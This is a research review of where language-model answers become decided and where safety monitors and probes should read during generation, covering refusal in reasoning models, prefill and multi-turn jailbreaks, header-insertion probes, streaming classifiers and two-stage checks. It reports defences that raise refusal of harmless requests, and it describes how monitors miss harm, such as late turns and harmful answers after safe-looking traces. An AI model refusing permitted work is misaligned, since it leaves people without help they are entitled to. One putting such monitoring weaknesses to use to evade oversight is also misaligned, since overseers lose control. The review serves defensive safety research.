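In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", single tokens that change the final answer. They had GPT-3.5 answer 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position in an answer, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. This took about a million tokens per question.

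One question required the model to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. From that token on, nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer.

Other forks were harder to predict. In a problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by", although the bracket contained nothing needed for the solution.

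A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 27–43% of answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, and in none of the answers to a simple coin-flip task. In three of the tasks, many changes came in the middle of the answer, and three tasks had many near the end. Some of the late changes may only mark where the model writes its final answer. In one physics question, the outcome stayed open until the model wrote the first digit, when it chose "9" (54% probability) over "8" (29%).

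Unlikely forks can also add up. If each of 100 tokens has a 1.5% chance of leading to a different answer, the chance of avoiding all of these forks is 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated that this chance averaged between 13% and 33% on each of their seven tasks. The later tokens can therefore matter a lot together, even if the first token matters more than any one of them.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and none of the tasks involved refusing anything. Most answers also had no abrupt change, usually because one outcome was the most likely throughout.

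### Thought anchors

Reasoning traces are too long to resample at every token, so in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled at sentence boundaries instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect trace and ran 100 continuations from each boundary. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

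A resampled sentence often means the same as the original, which makes the original look unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared continuations of the original sentence only with continuations of replacements that differed in meaning. The sentences that mattered most by this measure, which they call thought anchors, tended to set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step.

An older method stops the model partway through its reasoning and forces it to answer immediately. By that measure, the calculations appeared most important. The results differ because a plan may make a calculation almost inevitable, but a model forced to answer right after stating the plan hasn't done the calculation yet.

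One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Expected accuracy fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and expected accuracy rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this effect.

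So a decisive step could come well after the opening in these traces. But the researchers had chosen problems that the model solved only some of the time, so something after the prompt had to determine whether it succeeded, whereas a problem it always solves would have no such step.

### Training only the uncertain tokens

Resampling measures whether the outcome is open. A cheaper measure is the uncertainty of the next token, or its entropy:

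H = −Σ p(v) × ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.95 and the other 0.05, it is 0.20.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculated the entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means the next token was almost certain. Only 20% were above 0.672, close to the uncertainty of a coin toss. Typical tokens in this uncertain group were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while word endings and fragments of formulas were typical of the rest.

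They then trained base models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. One version learned from every token, and the other only from the most uncertain 20%. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for school students) and average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% |
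|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 25.4% | 26.3% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 42.9% | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.6% | 56.7% | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only 20% of the tokens did not reduce performance, and improved it in the larger models. Training on only the other 80% worked much worse.

The gradient formula for fine-tuning explains part of this, since near-certain tokens contribute little to training, but it doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training on uncertain tokens keeps the model exploring different approaches. The models also wrote longer answers, about 7,200 tokens on average for the largest compared with 5,800, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain.

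These results concern where training is effective. A second experiment comes closer to measuring where an intervention changes the outcome. Making the model choose more predictably at the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy much more than doing so at the other tokens.

An uncertain token isn't necessarily a forking token. A model may give "thus" and "so" similar probabilities when either leads to the same answer. High entropy shows only that the next token is uncertain, so resampling is needed to tell whether the choice affects the answer.

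### The branching factor

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses entropy to measure how the choice of next tokens narrows as an answer gets longer. Its branching factor is exp(H̄), where H̄ is the average entropy per token. A value of 12 means the model effectively has 12 equally likely choices at each step.

Alignment training lowered the branching factor by two to five times overall, and at the start of an answer it could drop from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also usually fell as the answer went on, in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt was random characters.

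To find the cause of the decline, the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. A model seems to narrow its choices because it conditions on what it has written, and alignment training makes the range narrower from the start.

In another experiment, a small aligned model supplied a word whenever a large base model was unsure of the next one. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. This fits Qi and colleagues' evidence that a few refusal words are enough to make a base model continue refusing.

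More than one outcome can remain possible when the branching factor is low. At 1.2 choices per token, there are effectively 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, ways to write the next 100 tokens. Those continuations could all refuse, or half of them could comply.

In another experiment, Yang, Li and Holtzman cut a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers at the 25th and 200th tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped, more sharply at the later cut. They conclude that the model had committed to a path. But new endings sampled the same way from typical partial answers should be correct as often, on average, as the original endings, so something else probably contributed to the drop, such as cutting only answers that had turned out well.

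### When reasoning models settle on refusal

Two research groups have applied resampling to refusal, and their results seem to conflict. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five traces per request and five answers per trace. Answers to the same request varied much less when they followed the same trace. The trace therefore determines much of the decision to refuse or comply, at least for requests where a model sometimes does each.

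They then chose 32 requests per model whose outcome depended strongly on the trace, and resampled ten times after each sentence. In a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model, the outcome was often clear after the first sentence. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it became clear only gradually.

Small differences in the Llama model's first sentence could reverse the outcome. For a request about identity theft, an opening that contained "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" led to refusal in all 15 continuations. Another began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" and almost always led to compliance. A Qwen model trained on R1's output responded similarly to the same sentences. A third opening also began with "I'm trying to figure out" but mostly led to refusal. This counts against one possible explanation, that the first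 opening leads to refusal because it presents the request as someone else's, while the second leads to compliance because it presents the task as the model's own.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained to imitate traces may learn to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve the same function. GPT-OSS-20B was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety rules. It is also more than twice the size of the Llama model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

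Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that reasoning changes very little. They studied GPT-OSS-20B and models from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Phi-4 families. A probe on the activations at the first token of the trace predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a score of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The word at that position predicted almost nothing. The signal rose sharply near the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues had found signs of an upcoming refusal in ordinary chat models.

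*First Token Matters* (2026) also finds that the first word reveals little about whether the answer will be safe. In a model's last layers, "Okay" and "Alright" became the leading candidates before both safe and harmful answers.

A probe shows only that the outcome is predictable. To test whether the rest of the trace could still change the outcome, Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers with one of the two outcomes. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The variation was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. If every request were equally uncertain, 0.2 would correspond to a split of about 95 to 5.

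Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between sentences leaning towards refusal and sentences leaning towards compliance. Most of these switches, 71–92% depending on the model, had no statistically significant effect on the answer.

This is good evidence that much apparent deliberation has no effect, but the method has a weakness. The researchers sampled final answers from a shortened trace, which is close to the forced-answer method that missed the turning point in the binary problem. If a model has to answer straight after the cut, low variation shows only that it has a firm answer at that point, and further reasoning could still change it.

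Averaging over many requests can also hide the uncertain ones. Suppose the outcome is clear from the start for 90% of requests and stays 50/50 until the last sentence for the other 10%. The average variation is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is below 0.2. This could reconcile the two results for GPT-OSS-20B, since Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests whose outcome was open.

Comparing answers with and without reasoning avoids the first weakness. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 of each per request. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and whether the requests were harmful. Where it changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

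The end of the trace can matter too. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a probe's refusal score through the traces of reasoning models. In models with poor safety results, the score stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped steeply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The drop comes where the visible answer is about to begin, so this point may act as a second start to the response.

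Refusals seem to depend on both the written reasoning and the activations. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), steering reversed 39% of a DeepSeek model's refusals when its original reasoning trace was kept, but 94% when the model rewrote the trace under steering.

### Giving the decision its own place

Where the outcome is decided also depends on how developers make a model answer. Ma and colleagues used this to build a defence in which models assess the user's intent and write "COMPLY" or "REFUSE" before they reply. It targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages.

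The models were trained with reinforcement learning on conversations known to be harmful or harmless. In the simpler version, the software checks only whether the last decision matches the known type of conversation and whether a reply follows. The table gives the average share of safe answers across five sets of attacks, and the share of harmless requests refused in one standard test.

| Model | Safe answers | Harmless requests refused |
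|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1, new format only | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1, format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3, original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3, new format only | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3, format and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |

The gain in safety is large, but the models also refused far more harmless requests.

Ma and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained models and untrained ones using the same format. They measured it along a reply by the original model, which contained no assessment or decision. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment would normally appear, peaked at about where the decision would, and then faded. In ordinary refusal training, it peaks at the first few tokens. Because the reply contained no decision, the later peak doesn't show directly that training changed the decision token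 most.

Their intervention is better evidence. In 104 held-out attacks, they replaced the model's assessment and decision with a standard text ending in a label they chose. Before training, forcing "COMPLY" made safety fall sharply, and forcing "REFUSE" made every reply safe. After training, replies were much safer even when the label was "COMPLY", and in one Llama model the forced label made almost no difference. Training had evidently changed how the models reply as well as which label they choose.

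Removing the decision line from the format did more damage than any other change tested. Without it, the trained Llama model resisted human-written attacks less well than the original model did. Removing the assessment did much less damage.

The protection was still fairly shallow. When the researchers forced a refusal label and then prefilled just a few tokens of a harmful reply, the untrained models lost most of their safety. The trained Llama model resisted short prefills well and longer ones less well. Training helped Qwen3 only slightly, and the advantage disappeared as the prefill grew.

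### The start or the points of uncertainty

This evidence has two possible explanations. The first tokens of a text may have the most influence because everything later depends on them. Or tokens may have the most influence wherever the outcome is still undecided, which in a short answer is only at the start.

A little probability theory supports the second view for text the model writes freely. Let qₜ be the chance of an eventual refusal after t tokens. It equals the average of the values that qₜ₊₁ could take, and by the end of the answer it must be 0 or 1. It follows that

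q₀(1 − q₀) = Σₜ E[(qₜ − qₜ₋₁)²]

The left side depends only on how uncertain the outcome is after the model reads the prompt, and the right side divides that amount among the positions. For a request with a 50% chance of refusal, the total is 0.25. If the first sentence moves that chance to 5% or 95% with equal probability, it accounts for 0.45² = 0.2025, or 81% of the total. The hundredth sentence could account for the same share under this formula.

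That accounts well for the mathematics traces and for borderline requests, but not for prefill attacks. The Llama 2 chat model started nearly every answer to a harmful request with a stock refusal, so its opening was one of the least uncertain parts of the process. Forcing a different opening still changed the outcome in about half of the cases. The opening mattered because the model would continue an alternative once it was there, even though it would almost never choose that alternative by itself. Resampling would therefore hardly ever find it.

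Ri and colleagues also tested three existing defences that insert safety reminders at different places in the reasoning. Each cell shows the share of harmful requests the model answered, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Model | No reminder | At the start of the trace | Where entropy suggests a decision | At regular intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% |
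| Olmo 3 7B | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 38.0% / 43.5% |
| Phi-4 | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 32.7% / 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 29.8% / 42.7% |

Qwen3 was the only model in which reminders at the start were clearly best at reducing harmful answers. In the other three, placing them by entropy worked about as well. The reminders differed in wording and number as well as position, so this isn't a fair test of how much position matters. Nearly all the reductions in harm came with more refusals of harmless requests, which suggests the reminders mostly pushed the models towards refusing.

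For clearly harmful requests, the evidence suggests that the start of the trace, or even the end of the prompt, matters most. For borderline requests, the most important point seems to be wherever the outcome is still open, which was early in the DeepSeek model and later in GPT-OSS-20B. A fairer comparison would insert the same sentence at the start of a trace, at a point where resampling shows an open outcome, and at a random point. The models tested so far are small and open, so large commercial models may behave differently.

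Agents complicate the question because they keep receiving text they didn't write, such as tool results. Yang, Li and Holtzman tested a simple version of this by giving models a task, a partly completed plan and one message from the environment. The message confirmed that all was going as expected, reported an event that upset the plan, or contained random noise. The branching factor was higher after unexpected messages than after the expected one, though the difference was smaller in heavily aligned models.

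New information can therefore widen a model's choice of next words after that choice has narrowed. The experiment covered only one step and did not measure what the models then decided to do, so it doesn't show whether a surprising tool result would make an agent abandon a harmful task it had begun, or start one it would otherwise have refused.

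## Where a monitor should read during generation

Intervening on the first few tokens of an answer is often the easiest way to change how it turns out, but those tokens give a monitor very little evidence of whether the answer will be harmful. An answer that begins with "Here" could be a recipe or instructions for making a weapon.

Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, measured how evidence of authorship builds up over a text. They ran between 2 and 20 copies of a model, each steered with its own random vector at every token it wrote. They then fed the texts to an unsteered copy and used a small classifier on that copy's activations at each token to predict which steered copy had written the text. The predictions were close to chance on the earliest tokens and far more accurate later in the text. With two copies of Llama 3.1 continuing news articles, the classifier's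 F1 score was 90.5 out of 100 on single tokens and 99.1 when it used the majority prediction over each text.

The steering was equally strong throughout, so its strength can't explain why it was easier to detect at later tokens. The detector could detect the steering only through its effect on the words, and a few words weren't enough. Random vectors are unrelated to harm, so these scores don't indicate how soon a monitor could detect a harmful answer. A safety monitor can also use the user's request and the activations of the model writing the answer.

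### A new opening in the middle of an answer

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, use those activations by giving the model a second opening partway through its answer. While the model is writing, their method inserts another copy of the header, the markers that close the user's turn and name the assistant as the next speaker:

1. The model writes as usual until it reaches a checkpoint, for example every 25 or 100 tokens.
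2. The software makes a temporary copy of the text so far and adds the header, as if the assistant were about to begin a new turn.
3. The model processes the added tokens, and a probe reads its activations at one of them, in a single middle layer.
4. If the probe indicates harm, the software stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model continues the original text.

A simpler version without a probe lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header and stops the answer if they contain a refusal. It doesn't need access to activations, so the researchers could also try it on Claude Sonnet 4. After a harmful prefill of 100 tokens, that model refused less than 25% of the time. With the header inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

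The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The second column shows how often each method stopped the answer or refused after 500 harmful tokens, across four sets of requests. The third shows false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the fourth shows the worst false-alarm rate on seven sets of ordinary questions. In the first two rows, the false alarms are the model's own refusals.

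| Method | Harmful answers stopped | False alarms, alarming wording | False alarms, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0–1.3% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
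| Header, then a short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Header, then a probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The probe's detection rate stayed near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. This held for open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

The prefill results may somewhat overstate how well the probe works. A GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests wrote both the harmful answers used to train the probe and the harmful text in these tests, so the probe could have learned something about that model's style. A second test avoids this problem because the tested model, Gemma 2, wrote the harmful text itself. Four kinds of jailbreak prompt succeeded against it more than half of the time on average, and a check every 25 tokens reduced this to 2%, though the test used only 50 requests.

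The probe also kept working after fine-tuning that weakened refusal. Fifty steps of training on ordinary instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate after a 100-token prefill from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught over 99% of such cases after 1,000 steps. It caught about 90% when the fine-tuning data was harmful. Fine-tuning can evidently stop a model from refusing without removing the signs of harm from its activations.

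Each check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is, because the model reuses the keys and values it has already computed. A separate guard model with eight billion parameters needed nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer. The method lets some harmful tokens through before the next checkpoint, and it works only where the operator controls the software.

### Why the last written token is a worse place to read

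In every model family tested, a monitor worked better when it read activations at the header than at the last token the model wrote. As Llama 3.1's answers got longer, the activations for harmful and harmless answers separated more cleanly at the header but overlapped more at the last written token.

A likely reason is that the model has to predict different things at each position. After "heat the", it has to predict a noun, and its activations mostly concern what could fit there. After the header, it has to begin an answer, and refusal training taught it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at that point. In one example from Gemma 2, features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful passage, then became active at the inserted header. Inserting a line break instead of a header gave a weaker signal.

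If this explanation is right, the method takes advantage of shallow alignment instead of correcting it. The model has learned to check for harm at the start of a turn, so the software keeps starting new turns.

### From the prompt to the finished answer

A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model writes anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it reads the prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind now uses such probes in Gemini.

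A prompt shows only what the user asked for, not what the model will do. Attackers' requests also look much like those from people who defend computer systems. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1's activations right after the prompt overlapped between harmful and harmless conversations.

Checking the first answer token takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes its probabilities. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) adds up the probabilities of words that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry". This sum can be much higher for a harmful request than for a harmless one, even when a refusal is unlikely. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to the first few tokens.

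In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried to detect jailbreak prompts from the probability of the most likely first token, expecting models to be less certain when answering them. Against two groups of attacks on six older open models, the detection score ranged from 0.05 to 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.05 means the model was almost always more certain on jailbreak prompts than on harmless ones. Adding a short instruction before the request and flattening the probabilities raised the range to 0.75–0.97. Even so, the first token's probability mostly measures the model's hesitation, so it is little use when a jailbreak has removed that hesitation.

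In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that reads the prompt and then every token as the model writes it. They trained it on about 29,000 answers in which they had labelled individual words as harmful or harmless. Although the harmful words were spread roughly evenly over the answers, the monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

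The prompts may explain much of this early success. In the dataset, 68% of answers to harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 2% of answers to harmless prompts. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising a harmful prompt and then checking whether the answer opens with a refusal. Such a monitor might be slower to catch an answer that starts safely and turns harmful later.

A monitor that reads the finished answer has all the evidence, but it protects the user only if the software withholds the answer until the monitor has checked it.

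Reading the prompt and the answer separately also loses information, because some answers look harmless without the question. Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer as it streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system in which a single classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.

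### The cost of checking often

Frequent checks catch harm sooner, but each one is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of its checks, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Checking a harmless 1,000-token answer ten times gives a 1% chance of a false alarm. Checking every 25 tokens gives 4%, and checking every token gives 63%. To keep that chance at 1% while checking every token, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 100,000 checks.

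Errors at neighbouring tokens usually occur together, so the real share of harmless answers flagged when checking every token should be below 63%, but it can still be high. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on finished answers, then applied them after every token. The table shows the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged by these classifiers and by the monitor designed to read partial answers.

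| Classifier size | Finished answer only | Same training, every token | Designed for partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.2% | 12.4% | 3.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 36.8% | 2.3% |

Some of the increase in the third column comes from giving unfinished text to classifiers trained only on finished answers. The last column shows that suitable training can remove most of it.

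Waiting for several flagged tokens before stopping the answer also reduces false alarms. In the example above, requiring five flags instead of one would cut them from 63% to 0.4%. But the monitor then misses more harmful answers. As Li and colleagues raised the number of flags required, the share of stopped answers that were really harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%.

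### Running averages

A running average has a similar effect. If zₜ is a probe's score at token t, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the monitor averages scores over the last 16 tokens, harmless text scores 0, and the alarm goes off when the average reaches 2. A single stray score of 8 raises the average only to 0.5, so it doesn't set off the alarm. In a harmful passage where every token scores 3, the alarm goes off at the eleventh token, ten tokens later than it would if it used single-token scores. In practice, Cunningham and colleagues replace this with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, so the software has to store only one number.

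A monitor that averages a probe's scores across tokens shouldn't average over too much text. If 20 consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token input are harmful, they make up only 1% of an average over the whole input, but they can fill a ten-token window. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. One of their better designs averages the scores in each ten-token window and uses the highest average.

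Training a probe to read partial answers raises another problem, because the labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless beginning, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight in the loss:

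wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Positions that the probe already rates as harmful get the most weight, so the probe can rate the beginning of both exchanges as harmless and flag harm only when it appears. Li and colleagues instead trained their monitor to anticipate harm that the model had not yet written, which allows earlier stops but makes the monitor more dependent on guessing.

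### Two-stage checks

In a two-stage check, a monitor that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. The first monitor can then raise many false alarms without interrupting users.

In Anthropic's version, a probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the final refusal rate was 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the escalated exchanges. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate is lower than 0.05%.

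Anthropic also paid testers to attack several versions of the system. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Costs are given relative to the oldest system.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Cost | Requests refused in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
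| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is too few to rank them against each other. Their combined rate was less than half that of the older system, though the systems protected different Claude models. The evidence that the newer systems use less compute is much clearer.

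Google DeepMind's two-stage check uses the probe alone when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large. The combination cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every request.

### Predicting the answer from the reasoning

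Reasoning traces give a monitor much more text to read before the answer begins. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how early a probe could predict whether a model's final answer to a harmful request would be safe. The probe read the activations at the end of each sentence in the trace. Its F1 score for identifying safe answers rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that the probe needs about half of the trace to predict reliably.

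In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran probes at every token of the traces of seven reasoning models. Predictions of harmful answers improved gradually over the trace, while predictions of wrong answers to mathematics problems were nearly as good after 5% of the trace as at the end. The best place for a monitor to read therefore depends on what it is meant to detect.

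A single token was also an unreliable place to read. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's reading of the latest token changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Detection of harmful answers averaged 72.0% when the probe read only the last token and 92.5% when it combined readings from the whole prompt and trace. Guessing would score 50%. This agrees with the weak results for the last written token in *Any-Depth Alignment* and suggests that combining many readings can solve the problem without an inserted header.

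In several open models, Ri and colleagues could predict refusal well earlier, from the first token of the trace. The models Chan and colleagues studied had lost some of their safety training through later fine-tuning on mathematics and science, which may have left the outcome undecided for longer.

It is also unclear how much a monitor gains from reading activations instead of text. On one set of harmful requests, Chan and colleagues' probe scored 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano reading the same traces. But *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested whether monitors could detect particular steps of security reasoning in a trace, and found no clear difference between probes and text classifiers over the first 256 reasoning tokens of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Activations may help more with predicting what comes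 next than with recognising what the model has already written.

A monitor has to read the answer even when the reasoning trace looks safe. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that a safe-looking trace was followed by a harmful answer in 3–12% of cases, depending on the model and the requests. Their probes caught only about 40% of these cases when tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate.

Further training can make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that it improved predictions of a model's final safety from partial traces on three benchmarks, both for a probe and for two monitors that read the text.

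### Where to place the checks

For short answers, the evidence supports checking the prompt and then reading the answer together with the prompt as it streams. The first token is too unreliable to be the only check. A short delay before text reaches the user would cover most of the time a monitor needs. Suppose the software shows text 50 tokens behind the model and checks every 25 tokens, using an average that takes about ten tokens to react. If the monitor detects a harmful passage, it can stop the answer before the user sees any of it.

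In long reasoning, the monitor's main check can wait until the trace is complete. Users usually see the answer only after that, so a late check wastes some computation but exposes no one to harm, provided the model can't take actions while it reasons. The most useful check is therefore right before the answer, with readings combined over the whole trace. Checking any sooner could miss a change, because in some models the signs of refusal fade only in the last few tokens. Earlier checks could save computation by stopping clearly harmful traces, but they need a high threshold because predictions are weaker early in the trace.

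For agents, the evidence best supports reading just before an action takes effect. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) trained a monitor to predict from stretches of reasoning whether an unsafe action would follow, and found it too unreliable to deploy. A rule-based monitor worked much better. The model stated candidate actions as it reasoned, and the monitor recorded the safe ones. If the model settled on an unsafe action, the monitor substituted a safe one. This raised the overall success rate from 46% to 96%. However, the monitor had nearly perfect rules for telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and such rules usually won't be available for agents working on real computer systems.

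False alarms also add up over a long run. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, checking each of 200 actions would interrupt 18% of harmless runs, while checking only the 20 riskiest would interrupt 2%. A two-stage check suits agents because they can usually wait a few seconds for a slower second monitor before deleting a file or sending a payment.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest inserting the assistant header just before an agent acts, but they tested the method only on text answers. An action can be harder to judge than a harmful answer, because the same command might delete temporary files in one task and destroy someone's work in another. The probe would need to use evidence from the whole run, including tool results, and its training data would need to include both harmless and harmful uses of the same command.
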